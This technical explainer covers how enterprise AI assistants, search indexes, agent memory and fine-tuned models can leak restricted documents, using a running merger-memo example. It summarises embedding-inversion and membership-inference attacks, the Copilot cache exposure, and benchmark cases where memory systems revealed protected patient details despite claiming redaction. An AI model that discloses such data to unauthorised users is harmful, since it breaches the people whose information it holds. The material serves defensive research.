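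Drive has labels too, and administrators can set it to apply them by default or based on a file's content. If Ana saves a summary of the merger memo as a new Google document, the document may get a label this way. But the label depends on what the summary contains and where she creates it, not on the memo's label. A rule that matches the words "offer price" would miss a summary that says the company is prepared to pay well above the market.

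Slack, the workplace messaging service, takes a third approach. Its AI features summarise only messages that the person asking can already see. Slack's engineers explained in 2024 that they avoid storing the summaries where possible, so there is often no stored summary to label. When Slack does store one, it tracks which messages the summary came from and discards it if data loss prevention software removes any of them. The summary gets no sensitivity label, and once someone pastes it into a document, Slack's controls no longer apply.

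## Embeddings and search indexes

An assistant has to find the merger memo before it can summarise it. Many assistants search an index of embeddings, which lets them match a question about "the takeover" with a memo that only says "acquisition". The index is in effect a second copy of the company's files, with only the labels and permissions its developers build in.

### From a file to an index

Suppose the company builds its own index. The memo goes through five steps, and its protection can disappear at any of them:

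1. An extractor copies the text out of the file. The label is in the file's metadata and the permission list is in the storage system, so an extractor that returns only text leaves both behind.
2. A splitter cuts the text into *chunks*, often of a few hundred words, because a single embedding can't represent a long document in much detail. Each chunk is a new object and needs its own copy of the label and the reader list.
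3. An embedding model converts each chunk into its embedding, a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The model doesn't handle labels, so other software has to carry them past this step.
4. The software stores a record for each chunk, containing the vector, usually the text, and whatever other fields the developer has defined. Without a field for permitted readers, nothing later in the process can check them.
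5. When someone asks a question, the software embeds the question, finds the chunks with the closest vectors and adds their text to the language model's context. The reader list protects the memo only if the software checks it here.

Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service for building such indexes, can do some of this copying. Its indexer, a program that reads the sources on a schedule, can collect sensitivity labels from SharePoint and several other stores. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* explains how the indexer copies permission lists from one type of cloud storage. Both features are in preview. Microsoft says that without built-in support, developers have to write the permission checks themselves, work out who belongs to nested groups and change the code whenever someone's role changes. Some indexer features don't support labels yet, and an indexer that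 uses one of them skips labelled documents, which makes the search less complete but doesn't expose anything.

Each chunk comes from one document, so under the strictest-label rule it inherits that document's label and read permissions. The chunk's vector should inherit them too, unless converting the text into numbers removes the sensitive information.

### Recovering text from an embedding

It mostly doesn't. In 2023, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, a method for *embedding inversion*, which means reconstructing a text from its embedding. The attacker first trains a language model on texts paired with their embeddings, so that it can guess a text from a vector. The program embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen vector. A second model receives the guess, both vectors and the difference between them,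 and writes a better guess. After repeating this correction many times, Vec2Text recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens exactly. (A token is a word or part of a word, so 32 tokens make a sentence or two.)

The length of a passage makes a large difference to how much of it can be recovered from its embedding. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the released models and recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly. With a different embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, they recovered only 8% exactly, although most of the individual words were right. They also tried passwords from a real leak, which have little meaning for an embedding to represent. One of the two attack models recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of the hard ones, while the other recovered none.

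More recent embedding models are still vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text against commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many start with the same phrases. These rates are well below 92%, but the attack made at most five corrections and pursued only one guess at a time. In tests by Seputis and colleagues, pursuing several guesses in parallel raised exact recovery from 59% to 94%, so a more thorough search might recover more here too. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

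Some search systems index each page as an image and store about a thousand vectors, one for each small patch of the page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from its vectors. The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When the researchers used each redrawn page as a search query, the original came first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. Against a second retrieval model, that figure was 70.2%, and the attack recovered fewer words than picking the most similar public page.

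Attackers now need to know less than they did in 2023. Chen, Xu and Bjerva, in *ALGEN*, partially recovered text using a single data point to align the victim's embeddings with their own, and got the best results with about 1,000. The attack in *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs only a limited number of queries to the embedding model, with no training or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Liu and colleagues' attacker isn't told which model made the index, and identifies it by comparing the stored vectors with the output of public models. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares methods for reconstructing text and finds that they all still need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs. That requirement is easy to meet when the company uses a commercial model that anyone can query. Even a private model may not protect the text for long, since *Harnessing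 the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes how to translate embeddings from one model's format to another's without any text that both models have embedded.

An embedding should have the same label and readers as its source text. Exact recovery of a long chunk is still rare, but a sensitive fact, such as the existence of a merger, may take only a few words, and someone who steals the vectors today can try again next year with a better attack. Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting stored embeddings to the same standard as the source, as do Liu and colleagues. Restricting who may open a memo doesn't protect its vectors, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate access rights for the database that holds them.

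### What the defences cost

The usual technical defence is to add a little random noise to each vector. Nearby texts stay near each other, so search still works, but Vec2Text does much worse. Suppose the true embedding is z and the system releases z + ε₁. The attacker embeds a guess through the same noisy system and gets ẑ + ε₂. The difference that guides the next correction is

(z − ẑ) + (ε₁ − ε₂),

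and its noise term has twice the variance of either one. As the guess improves, z − ẑ shrinks and the attacker is mostly correcting for noise.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, overcame this by training another network to remove noise from both vectors before comparing them. They assumed an attacker who can query the noisy system but never sees a clean embedding. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01, a common choice, their attack raised the BLEU score from 0.19 to 0.49 on passages of up to 32 tokens. BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words. The score was 0.63 without noise, and doubling the noise to σ = 0.02 reduced their score only to 0.40.

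Adding more noise would help, but it also stops the search from working. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on Wikipedia articles. The middle column below gives the share of the ten nearest results that the search still found. Text overlap is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Noise σ | Nearest results still found | Overlap of recovered text with the original |
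|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.207 |
| 0.048 | 55.8% | 0.083 |
| 0.097 | 26.6% | 0.076 |
| 0.242 | 4.8% | 0.075 |
| 484 | 0% | 0.073 |

The persistent overlap of about 0.07 is probably just what any fluent English paragraph scores by chance, since a vector with noise at σ = 484 contains essentially nothing about the text. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead interpret the overlap as a sign that noise never fully stops recovery. If it is due to chance, σ = 0.048 stops most of this attack, but it also loses almost half of the best results. Chakraborttii and colleagues estimate that keeping 80% of the results requires σ below 0.02, where Wang and colleagues' attack still works.

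Adding noise that targets particular sensitive content may reduce the usefulness of embeddings less than adding untargeted noise. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports a method that reduced leakage from 60% to 19% on one dataset, while usefulness for the intended task fell from about 74% to 65%.

Rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits barely reduces search quality, but the evidence that it protects the text is mixed. On one dataset, Seputis and colleagues found that the BLEU score of the recovered text fell from 59 to 19 on a scale of 100, while the search score stayed at 0.281. On another, BLEU fell only from 36 to 27. In Chakraborttii and colleagues' test, 8-bit vectors retained 93% of the recovery quality. Both teams used attack models trained on unrounded vectors, but an attacker could train one on rounded vectors instead.

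A company can also multiply every vector by a secret rotation matrix, which leaves the distances between vectors unchanged. This reduced text overlap to 0.073, but the overlap returned to 0.215 once the researchers reversed the rotation. The defence therefore fails if a thief also finds the matrix, which the search server needs.

For page images, Liu and colleagues tried two defenses, merging similar vectors and storing vectors in random order. Each reduced word recovery to about 8%. A model that guesses where each vector belongs on the page largely undid the random order, raising the share of source pages ranked first from 3.8% to 93.5%. They haven't found a way to invert merged vectors.

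### Searching only what the reader may see

Carla doesn't need any of this to read the memo if the search returns its text. The company can prevent that by filtering before, during or after the search, or by keeping separate indexes.

Filtering after the search is easy to add to an existing system, but it can return too few results. Say Carla asks how the company's prices compare with the competitor's, and the assistant retrieves the four closest chunks.

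| Rank | Chunk | May Carla read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memo: price comparison | No |
| 2 | Memo: expected savings | No |
| 3 | Price list: standard licences | Yes |
| 4 | Memo: offer price | No |
| 5 | Price list: discounts | Yes |
| 6 | Price list: support contracts | Yes |
| 7 | Memo: timetable | No |
| 8 | Price list: training | Yes |

The search returns ranks 1 to 4, and the filter removes three of them. Carla's answer then draws on one chunk, although the index has four that she may read. Filtering first would have given the assistant ranks 3, 5, 6 and 8. Azure AI Search has a preview setting that, according to Microsoft, applies the filter after finding the overall top results, so the user always gets a subset of the unfiltered list.

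Developers can retrieve extra candidates to make up for those removed by permission filtering. If Carla can read a share p of all chunks, and permission is unrelated to relevance, she needs about k/p candidates to get k results. With p = 2% and k = 4, that is 200 candidates, and a search that retrieves only four has a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of leaving her with none. In practice, permissions often depend on the topic. Questions about the merger retrieve mostly merger documents, which Carla can't read. She may also infer from an unusually short list that restricted files matched her question.

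Filtering before the search avoids both problems, but it doesn't fit easily with how large indexes work. To avoid comparing a question with every vector, many use a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. The search starts at one vector and follows links to ones closer to the question. If the route to the price list runs through the memo, a search that can't touch the memo's vectors might never get there. Letting the search pass through those vectors without returning them solves this, but the search can then waste most of its effort on vectors it can't return. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes how searches of a shared index waste effort this way and also miss relevant results unless they look at extra candidates.

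With a separate index for each group, a search covers only vectors that the group may read. This takes more storage, since the index for every group that may read the price list needs its own copy of it. Someone who belongs to several groups needs a combined index or several searches. The same paper therefore recommends partitions for users who may read only a small part of the data, and a shared index with filtering for those who may read most of it. *HONEYBEE* (2025) also seeks a compromise by dividing the vectors into partitions that several roles can share.

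Separate indexes also do the most to limit the damage from mistakes. If a developer forgets the filter in a shared index, the mistake exposes every document in it. Wherever the filter runs, it must finish before the text reaches the language model, because a model instructed to leave out a restricted document may still reveal it.

### Permissions that are out of date

The filter checks a copy of the permission list, which can be out of date. Suppose the indexer runs every night at 2:00, and the company takes Ben off the memo's list at 9:00 on Monday. Ben can no longer open the file, but the index still lists him as a reader. Until Tuesday's run, the assistant can find the memo for him and summarise it. If that run fails, he can get at the memo through the assistant for another day.

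In Azure AI Search, a change to a sensitivity label reaches the index only with the next successful indexer run, according to Microsoft. If the service can't evaluate the labels at all, Microsoft says, it returns an error instead of unfiltered results. But an outdated label doesn't cause an error, so the search proceeds with the old label.

The delay matters when someone loses access, but not when the company adds a reader, who just has to wait a day. The company could run the indexer immediately after removing someone's access. It could also check the few chunks that pass the filter against the source's current permissions before sending them to the model, which takes a few extra lookups per question. Or it could search the source directly. Microsoft says that its retrieval service for SharePoint leaves the content in place and applies the existing labels and permissions, while a copied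 index offers only an "initial level" of document security.

Lasso (2025), an Israeli security company, announced that Microsoft Copilot could still return content from copies of GitHub repositories much more than a day after their owners had made the repositories private. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed and cached them while they were public. Lasso noticed the problem when its own repository turned up in Copilot, co-founder Ophir Dror told TechCrunch (*Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed*, 2025).

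Lasso extracted 20,580 repositories through Bing's cache, according to its research report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The exposure affected 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the repositories contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets. Microsoft called the caching behaviour "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. Anyone could have copied the repositories while they were public, so making them private could not guarantee secrecy. Still, Copilot kept answering from old copies of repositories that their owners would have seen marked as private on GitHub.

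### Vectors that survive deletion

Deleting a document from the index may not remove its vectors. In an HNSW graph, vectors are linked to one another, so removing one properly means repairing the links around it. Many databases therefore use *soft deletion*, which marks a vector as deleted and leaves it out of search results but keeps it in the graph and on disk.

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this on three systems, each with 5,000 Wikipedia articles. In ChromaDB, they deleted 500 articles through the normal interface, which then returned nothing for them. But when they read the index file directly, they extracted all 500 vectors, practically unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no working delete function, so every vector stays in the index. They couldn't read Weaviate's storage format, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion,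 which is consistent with the vectors still being there but doesn't prove it.

They then ran Vec2Text on the extracted vectors:

- From 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places.
- From 1,000 synthetic clinical records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers.
- From 100 real intensive-care notes, it recovered almost nothing, with a text overlap of 0.005. Further training on medical text raised this to 0.077, and a more thorough search for wording gave 0.232 on the records the researchers retained.

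To check the surnames, they ran the attack on 200 random vectors. Many of the resulting texts contained a name, but none of the names matched the surname of anyone in the test data.

The paper also concludes that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, but its evidence doesn't support this. The researchers used three other embedding models to judge whether the recovered texts resembled the originals, but didn't show that the attack could invert those models' embeddings. When they tried the attack on OpenAI embeddings, the overlap was only 0.020, which they attribute to a mismatch between the models.

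Carla couldn't carry out this attack through the assistant, because it requires access to the raw files. But a database administrator, a thief or someone with an old backup might have that access, and the deletion is supposed to protect the memo against them too. At the measured speed, one graphics processor could process a million deleted vectors in under nine hours.

Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes the deleted vectors from the current files. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted vectors and destroying the key, which is faster. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and the attack then recovered nothing. The method requires that the key be unrecoverable, but the ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave it recoverable on disk. Neither method affects copies of the index made before the deletion.

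## Permissions in agent memory

Each chunk in a search index copies text from one document, so it can have the same sensitivity label and read permissions as that document. An agent's memory is harder to protect because a language model writes the notes in it, often from several sources and sometimes from its own earlier notes.

### How memories are made from memories

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe how the memory system mem0 decides what to keep. After each exchange between a user and the assistant, it goes through five steps:

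1. The software collects the two new messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation.
2. A language model reads all of this and extracts facts worth keeping.
3. For each fact, the software searches an index of embeddings for the ten most similar memories.
4. The model compares the fact with those memories. It can add a new memory, extend an old one, delete one that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.
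5. The software stores and indexes the result, which later conversations can retrieve.

Suppose Ana discusses the merger memo on Monday, and mem0 saves the note "Ana is working on the merger". On Tuesday she asks about discounts in the price list, and the model extends the note to "Ana is working on the merger and needs the discount terms for it". The note now derives from both files, so it needs the memo's restrictions even though Tuesday's conversation was only about the price list.

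A profile of Ana that the model extends over months is therefore especially prone to label creep. Deleting a memory can also reveal information. For example, after talking to Ana, the model might delete a note that the company plans no acquisitions this year, and Carla may notice that the note is gone.

Mem0, the company behind mem0, has since simplified the loop. It says the algorithm it released in April 2026 only adds memories and never overwrites or deletes them. This makes lineage easier to record, because a stored memory no longer gains new sources. But the new algorithm also gives more weight to facts from the agent, such as its confirmation that it has done something. An agent's reply may draw on memories it has just retrieved, so new memories can still be made from old ones.

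### What mem0, MemGPT, A-MEM and Zep record

A memory system can protect a note only if it records where the note came from and who may read it. Most designs record little about either.

mem0 tags each memory with identifiers for a user, an agent, an application and a session, as Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* explains. Developers use these tags as search filters. The tags show whose memory it is, but not which documents it came from or who may read those documents. They can also make a note easier to find than a developer expects. If a developer tags a note with both Ana and the shared assistant, mem0 stores one record under Ana and another under the assistant. A search of the assistant's memories on Carla's behalf could then return Ana's note.

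MemGPT borrows the idea of virtual memory from operating systems so that an agent can work with more text than fits in its context. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that MemGPT and similar designs assume a single user and make the whole memory visible. MemGPT's successor, Letta, does support sharing. Letta's *Shared memory* says that an organisation can own a repository of files and attach it to each agent that needs it. The files are in Git, which records every change, who made it and when, but not what the agent had read before writing a note.

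A-MEM keeps a network of linked notes. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of AI memory, describes how the system revises these notes over time. This complicates lineage, because if a new note about the merger leads A-MEM to revise an older note about the price list, the older note now derives from the newer one. The software would have to treat each revision as a new item to keep the lineage graph free of loops. A-MEM's links don't solve this, since two notes can be related without either being a source of the other.

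Zep keeps the most complete record of the four. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system stores the original messages as "episodes" and extracts facts about people and things from them. An index links each fact to its source episodes in both directions. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as no longer valid but keeps it. The model that extracts information also receives the previous four messages, so sound lineage would have to include those too.

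Zep also passes access information on to derivatives. A developer can attach metadata to an episode, such as the department it belongs to. Zep's *Agent access* explains that every fact or summary then carries the combined metadata of all the episodes behind it. An administrator can restrict an agent to certain values. For an agent with access to finance material, Zep's two ways of matching give these results:

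| Departments behind the memory | Exact match (default) | Subset match (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Visible | Visible |
| Finance and engineering | Hidden | Visible |
| Engineering | Hidden | Hidden |
| None recorded | Hidden | Hidden |

If a summary mixes finance and engineering, the default correctly hides it from an agent with rights to only half of its sources, whereas subset matching would show it.

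Under the strictest-label rule, an agent could read a memory only if it may read data from every department the memory draws on. Neither option follows this rule exactly. With exact matching, an agent that may read both finance and engineering data needs three rules: one for each department and one for the combination. With ten departments, covering every combination would take 1,023 rules.

Exact matching is also risky in rules that deny access. Suppose an administrator lets an agent read everything except memories classified as "restricted". A summary of one restricted and one public episode has both values, which doesn't exactly match "restricted", so under the documented rules the agent can still read it. Subset matching would block it, so an administrator might want exact matching for rules that allow access and subset matching for rules that deny it. Episodes with no metadata cause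 another problem. They add nothing to the combined set, so a summary of a finance report and an untagged merger memo would be tagged only as finance.

Zep offers these policies only on its Enterprise plan. An agent whose access key has no policies can read and change all the data in its project, unless an administrator chose a stricter default for the key.

### The intersection of the sources' readers

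Suppose Ana's agent and Carla's agent share a memory store. Ana's agent reads the memo and the price list and writes the note "The offer is final, so leave list prices alone until the announcement". Carla then asks her agent whether list prices will change this year. Ana's note may well be the best match in the store, and if Carla's agent retrieves it, the agent would tell her about the merger.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by applying the join when an agent writes a note. Readers in MAP-Graph are agents, not people, and an agent may read a note only if it may read all of the note's sources, so only Ana's and Ben's agents may read this one.

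When Carla's agent searches, MAP-Graph removes the notes the agent isn't allowed to read, then ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score. The trust score includes a factor of 0.45 for notes with private ancestry, but that penalty wouldn't be enough without the removal step. A merger note with a relevance of 0.9 would score about 0.41 and could still rank above a price-list note with a relevance of 0.4.

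One of the rule's two exceptions applies when none of the sources has a reader list. Every agent working on the task may then read the note, so an unlabelled memo gets no protection.

If the intersection is empty, MAP-Graph lets only the agent that wrote the note read it. An agent with permission to read every source would be in the intersection, so an empty one suggests that permissions changed after the agent read the sources, or that it received some of the content another way. Suppose Ana's agent loads one note that Ana and Ben may read and another that Ana and Carla may read, and the company then removes Ana from both lists. The lists now have no one in common, so the strictest-label rule would let nobody read a new note based on both. MAP-Graph's fallback would let only Ana's agent read it, even though Ana can no longer read either source. The fallback avoids storing a note that nobody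 can use, but it would be safer to hold the note until an administrator has reviewed it.

A search also checks the permissions of any source a note refers to directly, but not those of every ancestor. If the company takes Ben off the memo's list, this check can stop his agent from reading a note made directly from the memo, but a note made from that note may still list Ben as a reader. MAP-Graph can revoke a source completely, which blocks it for everyone and makes the system re-evaluate notes based on it, but that is a drastic way to remove one person.

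Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in corporate work, software engineering and research. Each task had four agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An ordinary shared memory allowed every observed attempt to read a forbidden note. A system that checked each note's own metadata but not its ancestry allowed 43%, and MAP-Graph allowed none.

Removing the permission filter raised the share of tasks in which the agents made the correct decision from 72.7% to 78.6%, because the restricted notes were useful. Every unauthorised read then succeeded, although a later check still stopped nearly all unsafe actions. A company that measured only completed tasks and unsafe actions would have concluded that removing the filter was an improvement.

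MAP-Graph cleared its memory after each task, so the tests don't cover notes that build up over months, when long chains of memories made from other memories would be most common.

### Checking permissions when an agent reads

Rezazadeh and colleagues store the origin of a note instead of a fixed reader list, and check it against current permissions at each search. Their system, Collaborative Memory, keeps two graphs, one showing which users may use which agents and the other showing which agents may open which resources, such as databases. Each note records the agents that contributed to it and the resources they accessed. An agent *a* working for user *u* at time *t* may read note *m* only if

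agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t).

Suppose Ana uses a finance agent that can open the merger folder and the price database, while Carla's sales agent can open only the price database. Ana's note fails both conditions for Carla, because she can't use the finance agent and her sales agent can't open the merger folder. If the company removes the finance agent's permission to open the merger folder, that agent immediately loses access to every note that lists the folder as a resource, without anyone having to find and update the notes.

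However, the rule checks which resources the agent may open, not which documents the user may read. If the company lets Carla use the finance agent for expense claims, she passes both conditions and can get the merger note, even though she isn't on the memo's list. To prevent this, the company would have to give the merger team a separate agent or make the check more detailed.

The system records the resources that an agent accessed while creating a note. If the finance agent writes a new note from an old one without opening the merger folder again, a developer has to make sure that the new note still lists the folder. This would happen often, because the system is designed for reusing notes. In a test with five users asking questions about news articles, sharing memory reduced calls to the underlying resources by up to 61%, while average accuracy stayed above 90%.

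In another test, Rezazadeh and colleagues gradually granted permissions and then revoked them. Users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. This is evidence that the access graphs work, but it doesn't show whether restricted content remained in the text of a note. The researchers used a language model to redact or paraphrase notes before storing them, and they acknowledge that such models can occasionally breach a policy.

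### Labelling single memories

Both MAP-Graph and Collaborative Memory can restrict a note because of something that happened to be in the agent's context. If Ana mentions that she likes short summaries while discussing the Highly Confidential merger memo, a strict system would label that preference Highly Confidential too.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each memory separately to avoid this. The system splits a conversation into segments with known sources and extracts possible memories from them. For each possible memory, it determines which segments support it, then searches for the least restrictive label that still covers enough of that support. It can find several such labels if none is stricter than another. Ana's preference depends only on what she said about summaries, so it could remain public, while a note about the offer price would get the memo's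 label.

This is attributed lineage, with the weakness described earlier. Suppose Ana tells the assistant "I'm busy until the 14th" while they discuss the memo, which gives the 14th as the signing date. The assistant might save "Contact Ana about new work after the 14th". Her message fully supports the note, but the assistant may have saved it because of the memo. Siddiqui and colleagues' method would generate the note again without the memo in the context, whereas AgentKernel's published steps only choose a label for the existing text.

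Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a label too permissive, particularly if an attacker blurs the boundary between sources. They accept the risk because labelling the whole session would make most memories unusable. They also rely on separate controls over the files and network addresses that a tool may use. Those controls could stop a malicious tool from sending the merger note to an outside server, but they probably wouldn't stop Carla's agent from reading it in the company's memory store. To prevent that, the design keeps memories private unless someone explicitly shares them, and never automatically shares highly sensitive ones between agents.

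Other systems leave more of the decision to software. *AIM* (2026) automatically classifies the privacy of each memory and enforces the result in the search index. Enforcing access in the index is sensible, but the classification may be unreliable, since models often changed their labels in Thornton and colleagues' tests. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) compares ten memory systems by how they decide who receives a memory. Seven, including MemGPT and A-MEM, use a fixed rule. Collaborative Memory and AIM use a policy, and the paper's own system learns who should receive each entry.

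### Testing shared memory with GateMem

*GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can share one memory among people with different access rights. For example, a patient's relative might be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results. The benchmark has 91 simulated histories set in medical practices, offices, schools and households. They average 223 messages and about 13 *principals*, people such as doctors, patients and relatives who write to the memory or query it.

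The benchmark asks 2,218 questions and measures three things:

- *Usefulness* is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers fully and correctly.
- *Access violations* are cases where it reveals protected information, or fails to refuse or redact when it should.
- *Forgetting failures* are cases where it recovers or confirms something that a user asked it to delete, or doesn't respond that it has no such memory.

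The combined score is usefulness × (1 − access violations) × (1 − forgetting failures), so an assistant can't make up for leaks by being helpful.

The researchers tested seven systems on six language models. One simply puts the full history in the context. Two search past messages, with or without information about who is asking and what they may see. The others are A-MEM, mem0 and two versions of ReMeM, which organises memories in a graph. These are the office results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

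| System | Usefulness | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Search with access policy | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| A-MEM | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |
| ReMeM-I | 59.7% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| ReMeM-S | 58.6% | 29.6% | 6.9% | 38.4% |

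No system did well on all three measures across the benchmark. The best single result came from GPT-5.4 with the full history in the medical setting, with 91.4% usefulness, 10.4% access violations and 2.3% forgetting failures. In the office setting, the same combination violated access rules in a third of the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the full history was the most consistent, with combined scores of 68% to 71% in all four settings, but its access violation rate was 19.3% in the office and 7.8% to 17.9% in the other three.

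mem0 had the fewest access violations in the office with GPT-5.4, but it also answered the fewest legitimate questions. It may have leaked less partly because it remembered less. Adding access policies to search worked well in the office but less well in the medical setting, where it reduced violations from 25.0% to 10.9% and usefulness from 64.8% to 37.1%.

Many leaks came from indirect questions. In one case, a patient's relative asked whether the chart under discussion was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. The correct response was to refuse. A-MEM and mem0 marked their answers as redacted, but each still linked the patient to one of the two charts.

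A language model graded the answers, and its overall figures were within about one percentage point of human grading on a sample. However, the strong results for using the full history may not hold in a company. The average history in GateMem is only about 5,200 tokens, while a company's shared assistant could accumulate far more than fits in its context and would have to search for the relevant parts.

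GateMem didn't test MAP-Graph, Collaborative Memory or AgentKernel. Their rules would be difficult to apply to some of GateMem's cases, because a single message can contain both an appointment time that a relative is allowed to know and a diagnosis that they aren't. A reader list for the whole message would either hide the appointment or reveal the diagnosis, so the software would first have to separate the two correctly.

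## Models fine-tuned on restricted data

An administrator can split a memory note if only half of it is secret, but nobody can split a model's weights this way. Fine-tuning software goes through the training texts in small batches. For each batch, it measures how badly the model predicted the next words, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. Training on the merger memo and the price list adjusts the same weights, so no part of them comes from the memo alone.

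Any answer may therefore depend on any training text, and the strictest-label rule gives the whole model the join of all their labels:

label(weights) = label(d₁) ⊔ label(d₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(dₙ).

A model trained on the memo and the price list is Highly Confidential, and only Ana and Ben may query it. If the company adds the legal opinion, which Ben and Carla may read, to the training data, only Ben may query the model. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) concludes that only people with access to the whole dataset, "if there are any", could safely use such a model. Probably no one could safely use a model trained on a company's entire mail archive.

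### How much a fine-tuned model reveals

This would matter less if models didn't retain their individual training texts. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) measured this retention, although for another purpose. They fine-tuned two open models on five datasets, then ran *membership inference* attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest attack checks how much probability the model assigns to the text, which usually rises after training on it.

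The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each percentage is the share of training texts that the attack correctly flagged while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts.

| Dataset | Training texts | Simplest attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate science questions | 360 | 81% | 100% |
| WMDP, questions on hazardous science | 2,936 | 93% | 99% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 4,089 | 81% | 81% |
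| RCV1, news articles | 45,622 | 86% | 97% |
| PubMedQA, biomedical questions | 200,000 | 16% | 98% |

On PubMedQA, the best attack recognised nearly everything by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a reference model. The simplest attack suggested that the model had memorised little. These results may overstate memorisation because the other texts came from different subject areas, so the attacks may partly have detected the subject.

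Using a model to recognise a text is also easier than making it reproduce the text, and might be enough for Carla. If she can see the model's probabilities, she can test the sentence "We will offer $40 per share" with every whole-dollar price from $40 to $59 and note which version the model assigns the highest probability.

### One adapter per permission group

One way to keep permissions apart is to train a separate adapter, the small set of weights that fine-tuning can add to a model, on each group of documents. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input x gives

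Wx + BAx.

Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers. Software can store many adapters and choose among them for each request.

In their PermLLM design, Jayaraman and colleagues group documents with the same access requirements into *domains*. The memo, the price list and the legal opinion have different readers, so each goes into its own domain and is used to train a separate adapter. When Carla asks a question, the software looks up her rights and leaves the memo's adapter switched off, so she can't get the offer price out of that adapter however she words her question.

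This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. It holds only if nobody can tamper with the record of Carla's rights, each training text went to the correct adapter, and the underlying model never learned the secret. PermLLM's definition of a correct response lets the model use shared weights as well as the user's adapters, so a memo in the shared weights would be available to everyone.

The design gets harder when someone may read several domains, as Ben may. The software can run all his adapters and average their outputs, merge them into one adapter beforehand, or use an adapter trained from scratch on the combined documents. Jayaraman and colleagues compared these methods by measuring how far accuracy fell when they switched from the right adapters to those for other domains. A small drop usually meant that the combination had stopped answering well even in its own domains. These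 are the drops for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, with two domains combined:

| Dataset | Averaged outputs | Merged adapters | Retrained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| SimpleQA | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| RCV1 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Beyond two domains, averaging broke down almost completely. Merging degraded more slowly, and retraining continued to work well.

Retraining takes more compute because each combination of domains needs its own adapter. Suppose Ana may read the memo and the price list, Ben may read all three documents, and Carla may read the price list and the opinion. They need three separate adapters, all trained on the price list. With n domains there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, although a company needs adapters only for the combinations its employees can access. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't scale well beyond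 a handful of domains or support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps.

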